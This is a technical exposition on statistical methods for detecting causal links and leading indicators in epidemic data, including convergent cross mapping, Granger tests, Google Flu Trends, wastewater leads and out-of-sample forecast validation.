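Convergent cross mapping (CCM) was meant to detect causes that a Granger test could miss because, in a deterministic system, the target's own past may already contain all the information about its cause. In theory, CCM also shows no causal link between two variables that share a driver but do not affect each other, even if the driver is not measured. But the method depends on the system returning to similar states, and a record of a single wave contains hardly any useful matches because the epidemic grows and declines only once.

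### Testing the method on simulated epidemics

Cobey and Baskerville simulated two strains of a pathogen with the same seasonal changes in transmission. Infection with strain 2 could give some immunity to strain 1, but strain 1 never affected strain 2. They generated 100 datasets for each combination of interaction strength and noise, and applied convergent cross-mapping (CCM) to 1,000 years of monthly data without measurement error.

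When convergence was the criterion for causation, convergent cross mapping (CCM) always found an effect of strain 2 on strain 1 in simulations without one. It also often found an effect of strain 1 on strain 2, which was impossible in the simulations. Shared cycles explain most of these errors. If both strains peak every winter, the best matches for one January are other Januaries, when the other strain was also near its peak. The analyst can then reconstruct one strain from the other without any link between them, and the reconstruction improves with a longer record because it provides better matches. Annual sampling reduced false positives but missed some real effects, and differencing helped little. A test with seasonal surrogates, which keep the average yearly curve and shuffle the deviations from it, also had a high false positive rate.

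Because causes precede effects, a stricter criterion requires the affected strain's data to reconstruct past values of its driver better than present or future ones. With this criterion, CCM gave far fewer false positives, although it missed some weak interactions and did worse when transmission was noisy.

Even then, CCM was reliable only if the system stayed the same. With a constant transmission rate of 0.30 per day for strain 1, it missed the real effect in 5 of 100 simulations and never found a false one. At a constant 0.32, it missed 12 real effects and found one false effect. When the rate rose gradually from 0.30 to 0.32 over 100 years, it missed 29 real effects and found 44 false ones. Real transmission rates can change by more than this within weeks, for example when schools close or a new variant spreads.

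Cobey and Baskerville also tested the first 100 years of simulations that began far from their long-run pattern. CCM detected the real effect in only 19 of 100 runs, and a nonexistent reverse effect in 21. After the system had settled, CCM detected the real effect every time. A newly emerged virus would be in the unsettled phase.

They then applied the stricter criterion to weekly counts of six childhood infections in New York and Chicago, from intermittent periods between 1906 and 1953. In New York, six of the 30 possible effects were significant, where chance alone would produce one or two. For example, polio appeared to drive mumps and chickenpox. Chicago had two significant effects, neither of which appeared in New York. When the researchers used another method to build the lists of past values, only one of the eight effects reappeared. They conclude that the inferred interactions are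 untrustworthy.

### Humidity and influenza

The most prominent dispute about CCM in epidemiology concerns whether humidity drives influenza. In temperate countries, influenza and dry air both arrive in winter, so a correlation between them is weak evidence of an effect. Deyle, Maher and colleagues (2016), in *Global environmental drivers of influenza*, applied CCM to influenza records from temperate and tropical countries. The records covered nearly 20 years, according to UC San Diego's *New Research Uncovers Pattern in Global Flu Outbreaks*. Deyle and colleagues used seasonal surrogates to check that a shared winter did not explain the results. They concluded that absolute humidity, the amount of water vapour in the air, drives influenza outbreaks globally, and that temperature does to a lesser extent.

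In a 2017 letter of reply, "Does influenza drive absolute humidity?", Baskerville and Cobey ran the same analysis in reverse and found that influenza appeared to drive humidity in some countries. They argued that since influenza cannot change the weather, the method could not be trusted in the other direction either.

Sugihara, Deyle and Hao Ye responded that this was a misunderstanding of how CCM behaves when two variables are synchronised. If a driver controls another variable very strongly, the two move together, and each can reconstruct the other. A reverse result is then expected and does not disprove the forward effect.

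This explanation defends the theory but weakens the evidence from countries with strong seasons. If synchrony can make influenza appear to drive humidity, the results from those countries cannot show which variable drives the other. Physics, not the test, rules out the reverse effect. The results also cannot easily rule out that influenza follows another factor with a similar seasonal cycle, such as school terms or time spent indoors. Tropical countries provide better evidence because their seasons are weaker, but Cobey and Baskerville's simulations cast doubt on the surrogate test there too, since noise can create shared cycles even without seasonal forcing.

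Researchers have since tried to repair the method. *Inferring a causal relationship between environmental factors and respiratory infections* adapts the time-lag test to periodic variables. *False Causes, Meet Attractor Dimension* (Daon, 2025) describes a test that can reject a proposed cause. If influenza drove humidity, the humidity data would contain traces of the whole influenza system, so they would be at least as complex as the influenza data, as measured by the dimension of the attractor. The test rejected an effect of influenza on humidity in 46 of 48 US states, but it is weak when the variables are strongly synchronised. Rejecting that effect also does not show that humidity drives influenza.

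Different methods can also give different results for the forward effect. *Ozone as an environmental driver of influenza* applied three methods to weekly data from US states between 2010 and 2015. A regression and a method that screens out indirect links both found that higher humidity reduced influenza a week later, but CCM did not. All three found that ozone reduced influenza, but this agreement is less convincing because ozone peaks in the warmer months and the same seasonal pattern could affect all three methods.

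### Two simulated viruses

Kramer, Pirikahu and colleagues (2026), in *The limitations of non-mechanistic methods for characterizing pathogen-pathogen interactions*, compared several of these tests on simulated data for two viruses resembling influenza and RSV in a population of five million. Simulated people move from susceptible to exposed, infectious, recently infected and then immune, separately for each virus. While someone is infectious or recently infected with one virus, the model multiplies their risk of catching the other by $\theta$. A value of 0 means complete protection, 1 means no interaction and 4 means four times the risk.

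Six values of $\theta$ and three durations of the recently infected phase (1, 4 and 13 weeks) gave 18 settings, with 100 datasets for each. Each dataset contained ten years of weekly case counts with random reporting noise. The same annual cycle raised and lowered the transmission rates of both viruses by 20%, so the viruses tended to rise and fall together even when they did not interact.

The researchers gave the Granger and transfer entropy tests the exact seasonal cycle to adjust for. They also used a *generalized additive model* (GAM) to fit a smooth average seasonal curve to each virus, then measured the correlation between the remaining variation in the two series. The next table gives each method's *sensitivity*, the share of real interactions it detected, and its *specificity*, the share of datasets without an interaction in which it found none. The last column gives the share of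 reported interactions that would be real if half of all virus pairs interacted, calculated from these figures.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported interactions that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granger test | 80.6% | 31.0% | 54% |
| Transfer entropy | 92.1% | 33.3% | 58% |
| Convergent cross-mapping | 72.1% | 33.1% | 52% |
| Generalized additive model | 85.2% | 72.5% | 76% |

The Granger test gave a false positive in 69% of datasets without an interaction, although its nominal rate was 5%. A positive result would raise the probability of an interaction from 50% to only 54%. Ordinary correlations did worse than the methods in the table.

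Adjusting for the seasonal cycle greatly reduced false positives but still left many. The season acts on the transmission rate, and its effect on case numbers also depends on how many people are susceptible, which depends on earlier epidemics. Surveillance data do not record the number of susceptible people, so the researchers could not adjust for it. Many of these false positives may reflect real predictive information. RSV cases could help predict influenza cases by indicating how far the season has progressed, even though RSV had no effect on influenza in the model.

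Using 20 years of data instead of ten left the results largely unchanged, and CCM with seasonal surrogates almost never identified the absence of an interaction. Kramer and colleagues suggest that additional seasons add little because they resemble the earlier ones. *The calendar of epidemics* makes the related point that seasonal diseases will covary with anything else that is seasonal, and that unusual years provide more evidence about causes. Removing reporting noise led to fewer missed interactions but more false positives. Weakening the seasonal cycle did not consistently improve the tests, so even a slight shared influence may distort their results.

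The GAM did best, but its false positive rate of 27.5% was still more than five times the nominal rate. Unlike the other three methods in the table, it can show whether an interaction increases or reduces risk, but it cannot show which virus affects the other. It also assumes that the season follows the same pattern every year, and its accuracy depended heavily on the strength of the seasonal cycle.

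Estimates of interaction strength were not much more reliable. Estimates from the GAM and transfer entropy increased with the true strength, but by much less than they should have. CCM often gave larger estimates for weaker interactions.

The researchers also applied the methods to four to six seasons of influenza and RSV tests from Hong Kong and Canada, where their earlier transmission model had found that each virus reduced the risk of the other. The GAM found a negative relation in both places. Granger tests and transfer entropy found an effect of influenza on RSV in both, but usually none in the other direction. The effect was stronger in Canada according to the Granger test and in Hong Kong according to transfer entropy. CCM typically found an interaction in Hong Kong, but neither version of it found an effect of influenza on RSV in Canada. The true interaction in these data is unknown.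 Agreement between the tests and the earlier model is only weak support for the model, because in the simulations the tests usually found an interaction whether or not there was one.

Kramer and colleagues do not claim that the methods are useless in general. Granger tests and CCM have worked well for simpler systems, such as a predator and its prey, where one population acts directly on the other. The simulated viruses were also highly seasonal, and the methods may do better for infections with less regular outbreaks.

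### Modelling transmission directly

Kramer and colleagues recommend instead fitting a *mechanistic model*, a set of equations for how an infection spreads, like the one that generated their data. The model tracks the number of susceptible people, which nobody observes, and treats the reported cases as an incomplete and noisy count of infections. It represents the season, the loss of susceptible people and the interaction between viruses separately. The analyst looks for the parameter values that best explain the observed counts, and can estimate $\theta$ and the duration of the interaction with confidence intervals.

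Such a model requires much more prior knowledge than a Granger test. In the simulation, the latent period was one day for influenza and five days for RSV, and the infectious period was five days for influenza and ten for RSV. Immunity lasted one year for influenza and 0.6 to one year for RSV, and surveillance recorded 15% of influenza infections and 5% of RSV infections. An analyst with real data has to take each of these values from other studies or estimate it from the same series. Fitting also takes a lot of computing time, and models of more than two viruses need more efficient methods.

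A mechanistic model of the agency's wastewater data would include how long infected people shed virus and how long they take to reach hospital, which clinical studies can estimate. The model could also represent an intervention, such as a vaccine that prevents severe illness but not infection. It would then predict fewer admissions at the same wastewater levels, whereas a regression fitted to past data would keep predicting the old number.

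A mechanistic model that fits well can still be wrong. Cobey and Baskerville note that when data are scarce and an epidemic behaves in complicated ways, every such model gets part of the system wrong, and that even an accurate one cannot prove causation without controlled experiments. Kramer and colleagues recommend combining models with laboratory studies, such as infecting ferrets with both viruses. Their simulation did not test how well a mechanistic model would recover the interactions, and such a test would have favoured a model with the same structure as the one that produced the data.

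Mechanistic models also need informative data. In the Hong Kong and Canadian records, influenza peaked before RSV in almost every season, which left little evidence about how RSV affects influenza. Kramer and colleagues had encountered similar difficulties fitting their mechanistic model to the same data.

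## Leads that change between waves and places

Most lead-lag analyses estimate one relation between the indicator and the target for the whole record, but that relation can change from one wave to the next. An agency with data on three waves can analyse them together, which gives a longer series but averages over relations that may differ, or separately, which leaves perhaps 20 or 30 weekly points per wave.

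The better choice depends on how much the lead changes between waves compared with how precisely one wave can measure it. Suppose each wave gives an estimate of the lead with standard error $s$, and the true lead shifts between waves by a random amount with standard deviation $\delta$. If the agency predicts the next wave's lead from the latest estimate, the error variance is $s^2+\delta^2$. If it uses the average of the last two estimates, the error variance is $s^2/2+5\delta^2/4$. The average is more accurate unless $\delta$ exceeds $\sqrt2\,s$. In the earlier example of a 12-week wave, $s$ was 2.4 days, so the average is more accurate unless the lead typically shifts by more than 3.4 days between waves. But it takes many waves to estimate $\delta$.

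### Why leads change

An indicator's lead over admissions is the time from infection to admission minus the time from infection to a change in the indicator. New variants and growing immunity can alter either time, and they also alter how many infections lead to admission. *Understanding the leading indicators of hospital admissions from COVID-19 across successive waves* (Mellor, Overton and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the Alpha variant carried about a 62% higher risk of hospitalisation than the original virus.

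Testing rules can have a larger effect. In December 2021, Ontario restricted who could get a PCR test. *Omicron COVID-19 Case Estimates Based on Previous SARS-CoV-2 Wastewater Load* estimated that the region of Peel had about 6.5 times as many cases as reported at the peak of the first Omicron wave, and 18.7 times as many at the peak of the next. A regression fitted to earlier waves would have predicted far too many reported cases. If a restriction like this takes effect while infections are still growing, reported cases may also peak before infections do, making wastewater seem to lose its lead.

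*Use of Wastewater Metrics to Track COVID-19 in the US* found that wastewater in US counties tracked reported cases closely in the first quarter of 2022 and less closely in the next two, probably because home test results rarely reach health departments. The link between wastewater and hospital admissions also weakened, perhaps because of greater immunity, milder strains or less routine testing of new patients. *Wastewater-based Epidemiology for COVID-19 Surveillance and Beyond* notes that faster reporting of clinical data also shortened wastewater's lead.

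Laboratories also change their methods. In Montpellier, Liabeuf and colleagues found that wastewater led hospital admissions by 8 to 12 days during the pandemic, and that the lead varied with the wave, the variant and the vaccination rate. They had changed how they extracted the virus's genetic material in February 2023, three months before the date that separates their pandemic and post-pandemic periods. The national testing data behind several of their health indicators ended that June. They compared the two extraction methods using a plant virus common in sewage, but changes in the epidemic are still hard to separate from changes in the data.

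A correlation can also fall when the relation has not changed. In the earlier example of a shared signal with noise, wastewater and admissions had a correlation of 0.8. If the epidemic swings half as far and the noise stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.5.

*An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) reports something similar across 956 US counties. Many indicators became less correlated with case rates in February 2021, as cases fell sharply, but so did the counties' own case rates from one to three weeks earlier. Reinhart and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to a change in the case data, probably that counties had become more alike, rather than to the indicators. Any analyst can make the same comparison before concluding that an indicator has stopped working.

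### Three Omicron waves in England

Mellor, Overton and colleagues studied admissions at 121 National Health Service (NHS) Trusts, which are groups of hospitals, between October 2021 and August 2022. This period included waves of the Omicron subvariants BA.1, BA.2 and BA.4/5. The indicators were Google searches, phone and online queries to the NHS 111 advice service, rapid home tests, the NHS contact-tracing app and ZOE, a symptom-reporting app.

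For each Trust and wave, the researchers ran Granger tests with lags of up to three days and found the shift with the highest cross-correlation. They also used *dynamic time warping*, which matches each day in one series to a day in the other by stretching or compressing time, so the lead can vary within a wave. They also tested how well each indicator predicted admissions two weeks later, because public health practitioners considered 14 days enough time to act.

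Google searches and NHS 111 data led admissions in most places, by 5 to 20 days. The other three sources ranged from a week ahead to a week behind. Rapid tests trailed admissions in the BA.1 wave but had their strongest Granger results in the BA.2 wave, when the NHS 111 results weakened. The ZOE data had a median lead of more than ten days in the BA.1 wave and a shorter lead in the BA.2 wave. But the ZOE series stopped partway through that wave, and the researchers warn that its Granger results may reflect only the growth phase.

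The methods also gave different results. For searches about rare symptoms, time warping gave leads of more than ten days in both the BA.1 and BA.2 waves, but cross-correlation gave a shorter lead in the BA.2 wave. A change in lead in this study can therefore result from the method as well as the epidemic.

The good results for searches and NHS 111 are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers had already excluded sources that lagged admissions, and they took their search terms from an earlier screening of over 1,000 candidates. They smoothed every indicator with a method that uses later data and adds autocorrelation, which can both produce false Granger results. Their conclusion that no indicator was reliable in every wave and place is more secure, since these choices mostly favour the indicators. They recommend that forecasters use several indicators and allow for a range of leads.

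### Two waves in the United States

Schenk, Rauch and colleagues (2024), in *SARS-CoV-2 surveillance in US wastewater*, used samples taken from 189 treatment plants between May 2023 and June 2024, a period with two waves that peaked around September and New Year. For the ten states where the plants served the largest share of the population, they estimated wastewater's lead over hospital admissions both as the gap between the wastewater and admissions peaks, averaged over the two waves, and as the time shift with the highest cross-correlation. Positive numbers in the table mean that wastewater led.

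| State | Lead from peak dates (days) | Lead from cross-correlation (days) |
|---|---|---|
| California | 12 | 3 |
| Massachusetts | 12 | 4 |
| Alaska | 11 | 9 |
| Utah | 9.5 | 5 |
| Hawaii | 7.5 | 10 |
| New Jersey | 7.5 | 4 |
| Florida | 6.5 | 5 |
| Nevada | 2 | 2 |
| Nebraska | −3.5 | −4 |
| Idaho | −7.5 | 3 |

The paper's summary gives a lead of 2 to 12 days. That range excludes Nebraska, where wastewater trailed admissions on both measures, and Idaho, where it trailed on one. The two measures also differ by nine days in California and by more than ten days in Idaho. Much of the variation between states may be noise. In the 12-week wave used earlier, the level a week before or after the peak is 3% lower than at the peak, so a small measurement error can shift the measured peak by a week.

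The lead also seemed to shrink over time. The median peak in wastewater came nine days before the median peak in admissions in the first wave and four days before it in the second. Two waves are too few to tell whether this was a trend.

### Google Flu Trends

The best-known case of a changing relation is Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008. It used searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits in the current week that were for influenza-like illness. Its advantage was speed, because official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arrived one to two weeks late.

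Google's engineers compared 50 million common search queries with the official influenza figures for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. On data from 2007 to 2008, held back for testing, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, as Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) recount in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*. But the test period was another ordinary influenza season, so the test could not show how the estimates would perform in a different kind of epidemic.

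In spring 2009, a new H1N1 influenza virus caused a pandemic. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, calculated that the Google Flu Trends model captured only 3% of the extra doctor visits nationally. People had changed what they searched for. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), researchers from Google and the CDC, found in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that searches about complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis fell well below the level expected from earlier seasons. These searches made up almost half of the model's search volume. The wave also continued into summer, and people may use different search terms in spring and summer.

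Cook and colleagues found that the correlation between the model's estimates and the official figures was 0.29 in the first wave and 0.92 in the second. Pooling the waves hid this failure, giving a correlation of 0.91, because the second wave was larger and dominated the calculation. Olson and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.95 for nearly the same first wave. The results probably differ mainly because Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense media coverage, when the official figures spiked. So a couple of data points can determine whether an indicator seems to work in a wave.

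Google rebuilt its Flu Trends model in September 2009 with about 160 queries and data from the first wave. In the 2012–2013 season, it overestimated the extra doctor visits 2.7-fold, although its estimates still had a correlation of about 0.95 with the official figures. Correlation does not depend on scale, so it cannot detect this kind of error. The timing also changed between seasons. In New York City, the shifts that gave the best match showed the estimates leading emergency department data by three weeks in autumn 2009 and lagging by one week in 2010–2011.

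Google closed Google Flu Trends in 2015. Katsikopoulos and colleagues later compared it with a rule that repeats the CDC's figure for the previous week. Between 2007 and 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points and Google's was 0.38. With the CDC's figures as first published, the errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google.

The searches still contained useful information. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected each week's estimate with a model that used the official figures and Google's estimates from the previous three weeks. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–2013. The corrected estimates were also more accurate than the CDC's first published figures. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* updated the relation between searches and doctor visits every week.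 Adding the search data reduced errors by 16% to 53%, depending on how many past weeks the model used. Google's fixed formula had failed partly because it did not correct for recent errors.

### Rolling windows

Analysts also often study how a relation changes by re-estimating it from recent data. In a *rolling-window* analysis, they fit the model to weeks 1 to 26, then to weeks 2 to 27 and so on, and plot the results over time. The plot will show changes even if the relation is constant.

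If the true correlation between two series is always 0.5 and the weeks are independent, the estimate will lie between 0.14 and 0.74 in 95% of 26-week windows. Neighbouring windows share 25 of their 26 weeks, so an unusually high estimate stays high for months, and a plot of the estimates drifts smoothly as if the relation were slowly changing. Three years of data give 131 windows, but at most six that do not overlap. The highest and lowest of six independent estimates differ by about 0.4 on average, and autocorrelation in the data makes the difference larger.

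Significance tests are just as unstable. If wastewater always explains 10% of the variance that past admissions leave unexplained, a Granger test with one lag will detect this effect in about 38% of 26-week windows. Across two separate windows, there is a 47% chance that one result is significant and the other is not. An analyst could mistake this difference for a lead that had appeared or vanished.

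In *EpiFlow*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) ran Granger tests with two lags on 10- to 16-week windows of wastewater and COVID-19 admissions data from Virginia, covering October 2021 to December 2023. Wastewater often helped to predict admissions during surges, but at other times the relation weakened, reversed or ran in both directions. They conclude that the relation was not stationary.

That may be true, but their test can barely distinguish change from noise. A 12-week window with two lags leaves ten usable weeks for five coefficients. To be significant in an F-test, wastewater would have to remove 70% of the error left by the model without it. A likelihood-ratio test with the chi-square threshold would give false positives about 22% of the time. Adiga and colleagues recognise that chi-square tests may be unreliable here, and they compare their results with those from randomly shuffled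 wastewater values. But shuffling destroys the autocorrelation in the wastewater series, and autocorrelation can itself cause false positives. Both series also move more during surges, which makes a real relation easier to detect, so a constant relation could seem to exist only during surges.

They chose short windows partly because the data seemed less predictable over longer ones. Their measure rates data as more predictable when some orderings of three or four successive values occur more often than others. In a short window, this happens by chance even in pure noise, which would score more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 over ten weeks but only about 0.02 over a year. Part of the apparent advantage of short windows therefore comes from the measure.

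### Testing for a real change

If the analyst can say in advance when a change might have happened, such as at the start of a new variant's wave, a single regression can test for it. Let $D_t$ be 0 before that date and 1 afterwards:

$$y_t=a_0+a_1y_{t-1}+b\,x_{t-1}+D_t\,(c_0+c_1y_{t-1}+d\,x_{t-1})+u_t.$$

The coefficient $d$ measures how much the indicator's effect changed, and the null hypothesis is that $d$ is zero. If the date falls in the middle of the record, the standard error of $d$ is about twice that of an effect estimated from all the data, so detecting a change as large as the effect itself takes about four times as much data as detecting the effect. In the earlier power calculation, detecting an indicator that explained 10% of the remaining variance took 71 weeks of data for 80% power. Detecting a change as large as that indicator's effect would take about 284 weeks, or five and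 a half years. A non-significant $d$ is therefore weak evidence that the relation is stable.

Testing whether the length of the lead changed is simpler. The leads in the earlier two-wave example were 4 and 10 days. If each has a standard error of 2.4 days, the 6-day difference has a standard error of 3.4 days. The p-value is 0.08, so the data are compatible with an unchanged lead.

An analyst with no particular date in mind for a change can test the whole rolling plot with a residual bootstrap like the one for the Granger test. The artificial series come from one VAR with constant coefficients, fitted to the full record. Multiplying each week's pair of residuals by a random +1 or −1 keeps large errors in the weeks where they occurred. The test statistic is the highest rolling estimate minus the lowest.

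This accounts for the overlap between windows and for the search through all of them. It still assumes that the constant model describes the data reasonably well, which is doubtful for series that grow explosively.

### Pooling across places

The most promising way to get more data without mixing waves is to combine places. Ten regions in the same wave provide ten pairs of series, and if the wave reaches them at different times, the peaks also fall on different dates. In the US data, the first wave came earliest in the Southeast, and the second came earliest in the Midwest.

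A pooled regression should give each place its own intercept. Otherwise it mixes the question of whether places with more virus have more admissions with the question of whether admissions rise after the virus does, and the answers can differ. In the data of Reinhart and colleagues, a survey asking people whether they knew someone ill in their community was usually best at identifying counties with high case rates, while insurance claims with a confirmed COVID-19 diagnosis were best at following cases over time within a county.

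Adding an intercept for each week as well removes everything that affects all places equally, such as national news coverage or a holiday. The regression then tests whether places with unusually high wastewater levels, compared with the others that week, later have unusually high admissions. This test is stricter, but it discards whatever the places have in common, including much of the epidemic.

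Neighbouring places in the same wave are not independent. The same variant reaches them at about the same time, people travel between them and they follow the same testing rules. Their indicators may even share data. In the English study, Google's search scores described whole cities, and the researchers had to spread them over smaller districts. If the errors in any two places' estimates have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ places are worth only

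$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.3$, the 121 English Trusts would be worth about three, and no number of extra Trusts could raise the total above $1/\rho$, or 3.3. Low p-values at most of the Trusts are therefore much weaker evidence than 121 separate confirmations. To allow for this, an analyst can bootstrap blocks of weeks and keep all places together in each block.

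Pooling also does not remove the downward bias in autocorrelation estimates from short series. In a pooled regression with separate intercepts, the estimate of $a_1$, the coefficient on last week's admissions, is too low by roughly $(1+a_1)/T$, where $T$ is the number of weeks. With $a_1=0.8$ and 26 weeks, the bias is about 0.07 regardless of the number of places. Adding places makes the biased estimate look more precise, and an indicator that follows past admissions can then seem useful.

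Places may also have genuinely different leads. A *hierarchical model* allows for this by assuming that the true leads vary around a shared average $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$. If place $i$ has an estimated lead $\hat\ell_i$ with standard error $s_i$, the model's estimate is

$$w_i\hat\ell_i+(1-w_i)\,\mu,\qquad w_i=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}.$$

Shrinkage moves a noisy estimate towards the average but barely changes a precise one. For the ten US states, the leads from peak dates average 5.7 days with a standard deviation of 6.7. If each lead has a standard error of five days, which is plausible given how much the two methods disagree, then $\tau$, the standard deviation of the true leads, is about 4.4 days, and $w_i$, the weight on each state's own estimate, is 0.44. California's lead shrinks from 12 days to 8.5, and Idaho's lag of 7.5 days shrinks to about zero. If the standard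 errors were 6.7 days, noise alone would explain the whole spread and every state would get the same lead.

Mellor, Overton and colleagues recommend hierarchical models so that Trusts with strong indicators can inform the estimates for others, but they did not fit one. In such a model, estimates for small places should usually move furthest towards the group average, because their data are noisier. Schenk and colleagues found that virus concentrations varied more in the smallest fifth of treatment plants than in the largest, with standard deviations of 0.57 and 0.46 on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

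Pooling Trusts helps most in judging whether an indicator led in a particular wave. It helps much less in predicting whether the indicator will lead in the next wave, because a new variant or testing rule can change the lead everywhere at once. All 121 Trusts together provide only one observation of such a change, and three waves provide only two. Records from countries whose waves came at different times and under different rules would add more than records from further Trusts in the same wave, provided the countries measure their indicators in similar ways.

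## Whether leading indicators improve epidemic forecasts

An agency can't know in advance whether an indicator that led the epidemic last winter will do so again, but it can check whether the indicator would have improved its past forecasts. To do this, it has to forecast weeks that it did not use to fit the model.

### Forecasting unseen weeks

An out-of-sample test compares two forecasts of the same weeks:

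1. Pick a past week and set aside all later data.
2. Fit a model that predicts admissions from past admissions alone.
3. Fit the same model with past wastewater readings added.
4. Forecast admissions one or more weeks ahead with each model and record both errors.
5. Move forward a week, repeat until the record ends, and compare the average errors.

The two models should differ only in whether they include the wastewater readings. If they also differ in form, the comparison no longer shows what the readings contribute.

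Granger came to prefer out-of-sample tests to the F-test named after him. According to Ashley and Tsang (2014), in *Credible Granger-Causality Inference with Modest Sample Lengths*, the first users of his idea relied on in-sample F-tests. Granger grew worried after seeing many models that fitted their samples well but forecast later data very poorly. Analysts tend to discard models that fit badly, so the remaining models fit well partly because they were selected for it. Testing them on data from after the selection avoids this bias.

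Errors in an indicator's estimated coefficients also count against it in an out-of-sample test. If the agency estimates its regressions from 50 weeks, two lags of a useless indicator raise the average squared error on new data by about 4%. An indicator that truly explains 3% of the remaining variance would therefore make the forecasts slightly worse. It would still be a cause under Granger's definition, which compares the best possible forecasts rather than forecasts with estimated coefficients.

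Forecasters usually publish ranges as well as a single number, since a hospital needs to know how bad things might get. The usual error measure for such forecasts is the *weighted interval score* (WIS). For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the penalty is

$$\alpha(u-l)+2\,\text{dist}(y,[l,u]),$$

where the last term is the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range, or zero if the outcome lies inside. Suppose the agency gives an 80% range of 80 to 140 admissions. If 100 patients arrive, the penalty is $0.2\times60=12$. If 160 arrive, it is $12+2\times20=52$. A cautious range of 40 to 200 would cost 32 either way. The WIS combines these penalties over several ranges and the median forecast, and lower scores are better.

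### Why short records are hard to split

If the agency fits its models to the first 39 of its 52 weeks and tests them on the last 13, its estimate of each model's mean squared error will be very imprecise. Even with independent, normally distributed errors, the standard error would be 39% of the mean squared error. Testing both models on the same weeks removes some of this noise, because both tend to miss in the same weeks, but not enough to compare them reliably over 13 weeks. Ashley and Tsang cite simulations in which it typically took 80 to 100 test observations to show that a 20% reduction in mean squared error was significant at the 5% level. For weekly data, that is a year and a half to two years of test weeks, on top of the weeks needed to fit the models.

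A short test period may also be unrepresentative. Thirteen quiet summer weeks provide little information about an indicator used to predict winter waves. The analyst also has to choose where to split the record, which can change the result. Trying several splits and reporting the best one reintroduces the selection that the test was meant to avoid.

Ashley and Tsang's solution, *cross-sample validation*, uses every possible split:

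1. Choose a split after week $\tau$. Fit the regressions with and without the indicator to the first $\tau$ weeks, and use them to forecast all the later weeks.
2. Fit both regressions again to the later weeks, and use them to "precast" the first $\tau$ weeks.
3. Add up each regression's squared errors over all $T$ weeks, and calculate

$$F(\tau)=\frac{[RSS_R(\tau)-RSS_F(\tau)]/p}{RSS_F(\tau)/(T-2p-1)}.$$

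4. Repeat for every split that leaves enough weeks on both sides, and take the median of the results.
5. Use a bootstrap to find how large the median would be if the indicator were useless.

The formula is the same as for the ordinary F-test, but every error now comes from a week that was not used to estimate the coefficients. With two lags and 50 usable weeks, the agency would have 39 splits, from $\tau=6$ to $\tau=44$. The most uneven splits use six weeks to estimate five coefficients and can produce absurd forecasts, but a few extreme values have little effect on a median.

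In simulations with 30, 60 and 120 observations, this test had only modestly less power than the F-test and distinctly more than a standard test on held-out data. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of low power. If the F-test would detect an indicator 38% of the time, this test will not detect it more often, but a significant result from it is more credible.

Precasting assumes that the coefficients stay the same throughout the record, which is doubtful for a year that includes a new variant or a change in testing rules. It keeps the test weeks out of the coefficient estimates, but those weeks still influence the model if the analyst used the whole record to choose the indicator or its lag. In the Mexican measles study, the virus measure improved forecasts about twice as often when the researchers chose its lag from the full data as when they chose it from the training weeks. Precasting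 also uses later data that would not be available in live forecasting.

### Vintage data

Live forecasters also work with figures that later change. *Vintage data* are the data as they stood on the day of the forecast, including gaps and errors that the health authorities later fixed. An agency can test its forecasts on vintage data only if someone saved the old versions.

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, had such an archive for the United States. Its data sources differed in how quickly they arrived and how they were later revised. Medical insurance claims data arrived after three to five days, then changed in a fairly regular way for weeks as late claims came in. Online survey results arrived after two days and hardly changed. Reported cases arrived after one day, but health authorities revised them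 unpredictably. In the region around Charlotte, North Carolina, a false spike stayed in the case data until a correction on 19 October 2020, which also altered the earlier figures.

The researchers ran their whole analysis on both vintage and finalised data. The finalised data made the models look up to 10% more accurate than they would have been in real time, and also changed the ranking of the indicators. Two indicators used claims from different companies to measure the share of outpatient visits for COVID-like symptoms. They forecast about equally well on finalised data, but on vintage data the one with smaller revisions was better.

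Revisions that follow a regular pattern do less harm because a forecaster can estimate the final figure from the incomplete one, which epidemiologists call *nowcasting*. McDonald and colleagues did not do this, but they expect it would have improved the models that used claims.

### Five indicators in 306 regions

McDonald and colleagues tested whether five indicators improved forecasts made between June and December 2020. Three indicators came from insurance claims, one from a survey that asked people whether they knew someone ill in their community, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste. The target was the seven-day average rate of newly reported cases, 7 to 21 days ahead, in 306 groups of US counties that share hospitals.

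The baseline predicted future case rates from the current rate and the rates 7 and 14 days earlier. This simple model was competitive with many of the leading models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Each of the other models added one indicator at the same three lags. The researchers refitted every model daily to the latest 21 days of data from all regions, a total of 6,426 data points. Data from neighbouring days and regions are far from independent, but pooling them avoids the extreme shortage of data in a single region.

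Four of the five indicators modestly improved the forecasts on average, and the fifth, one of the claims series, made little difference. Even the best models were only about 20% better than a forecast that repeated the latest value, and about 10% better at the longest horizons. Part of that improvement was due to the baseline.

To check that the gains came from the information in the indicators, McDonald and colleagues replaced each indicator with random draws from its own history, which gave essentially no improvement. The real indicators may still have helped for a reason other than early warning. The benefits were less clear for whole states, where case counts are less noisy. The researchers suggest that in smaller regions an indicator mainly reduces noise, much as averaging two measurements does.

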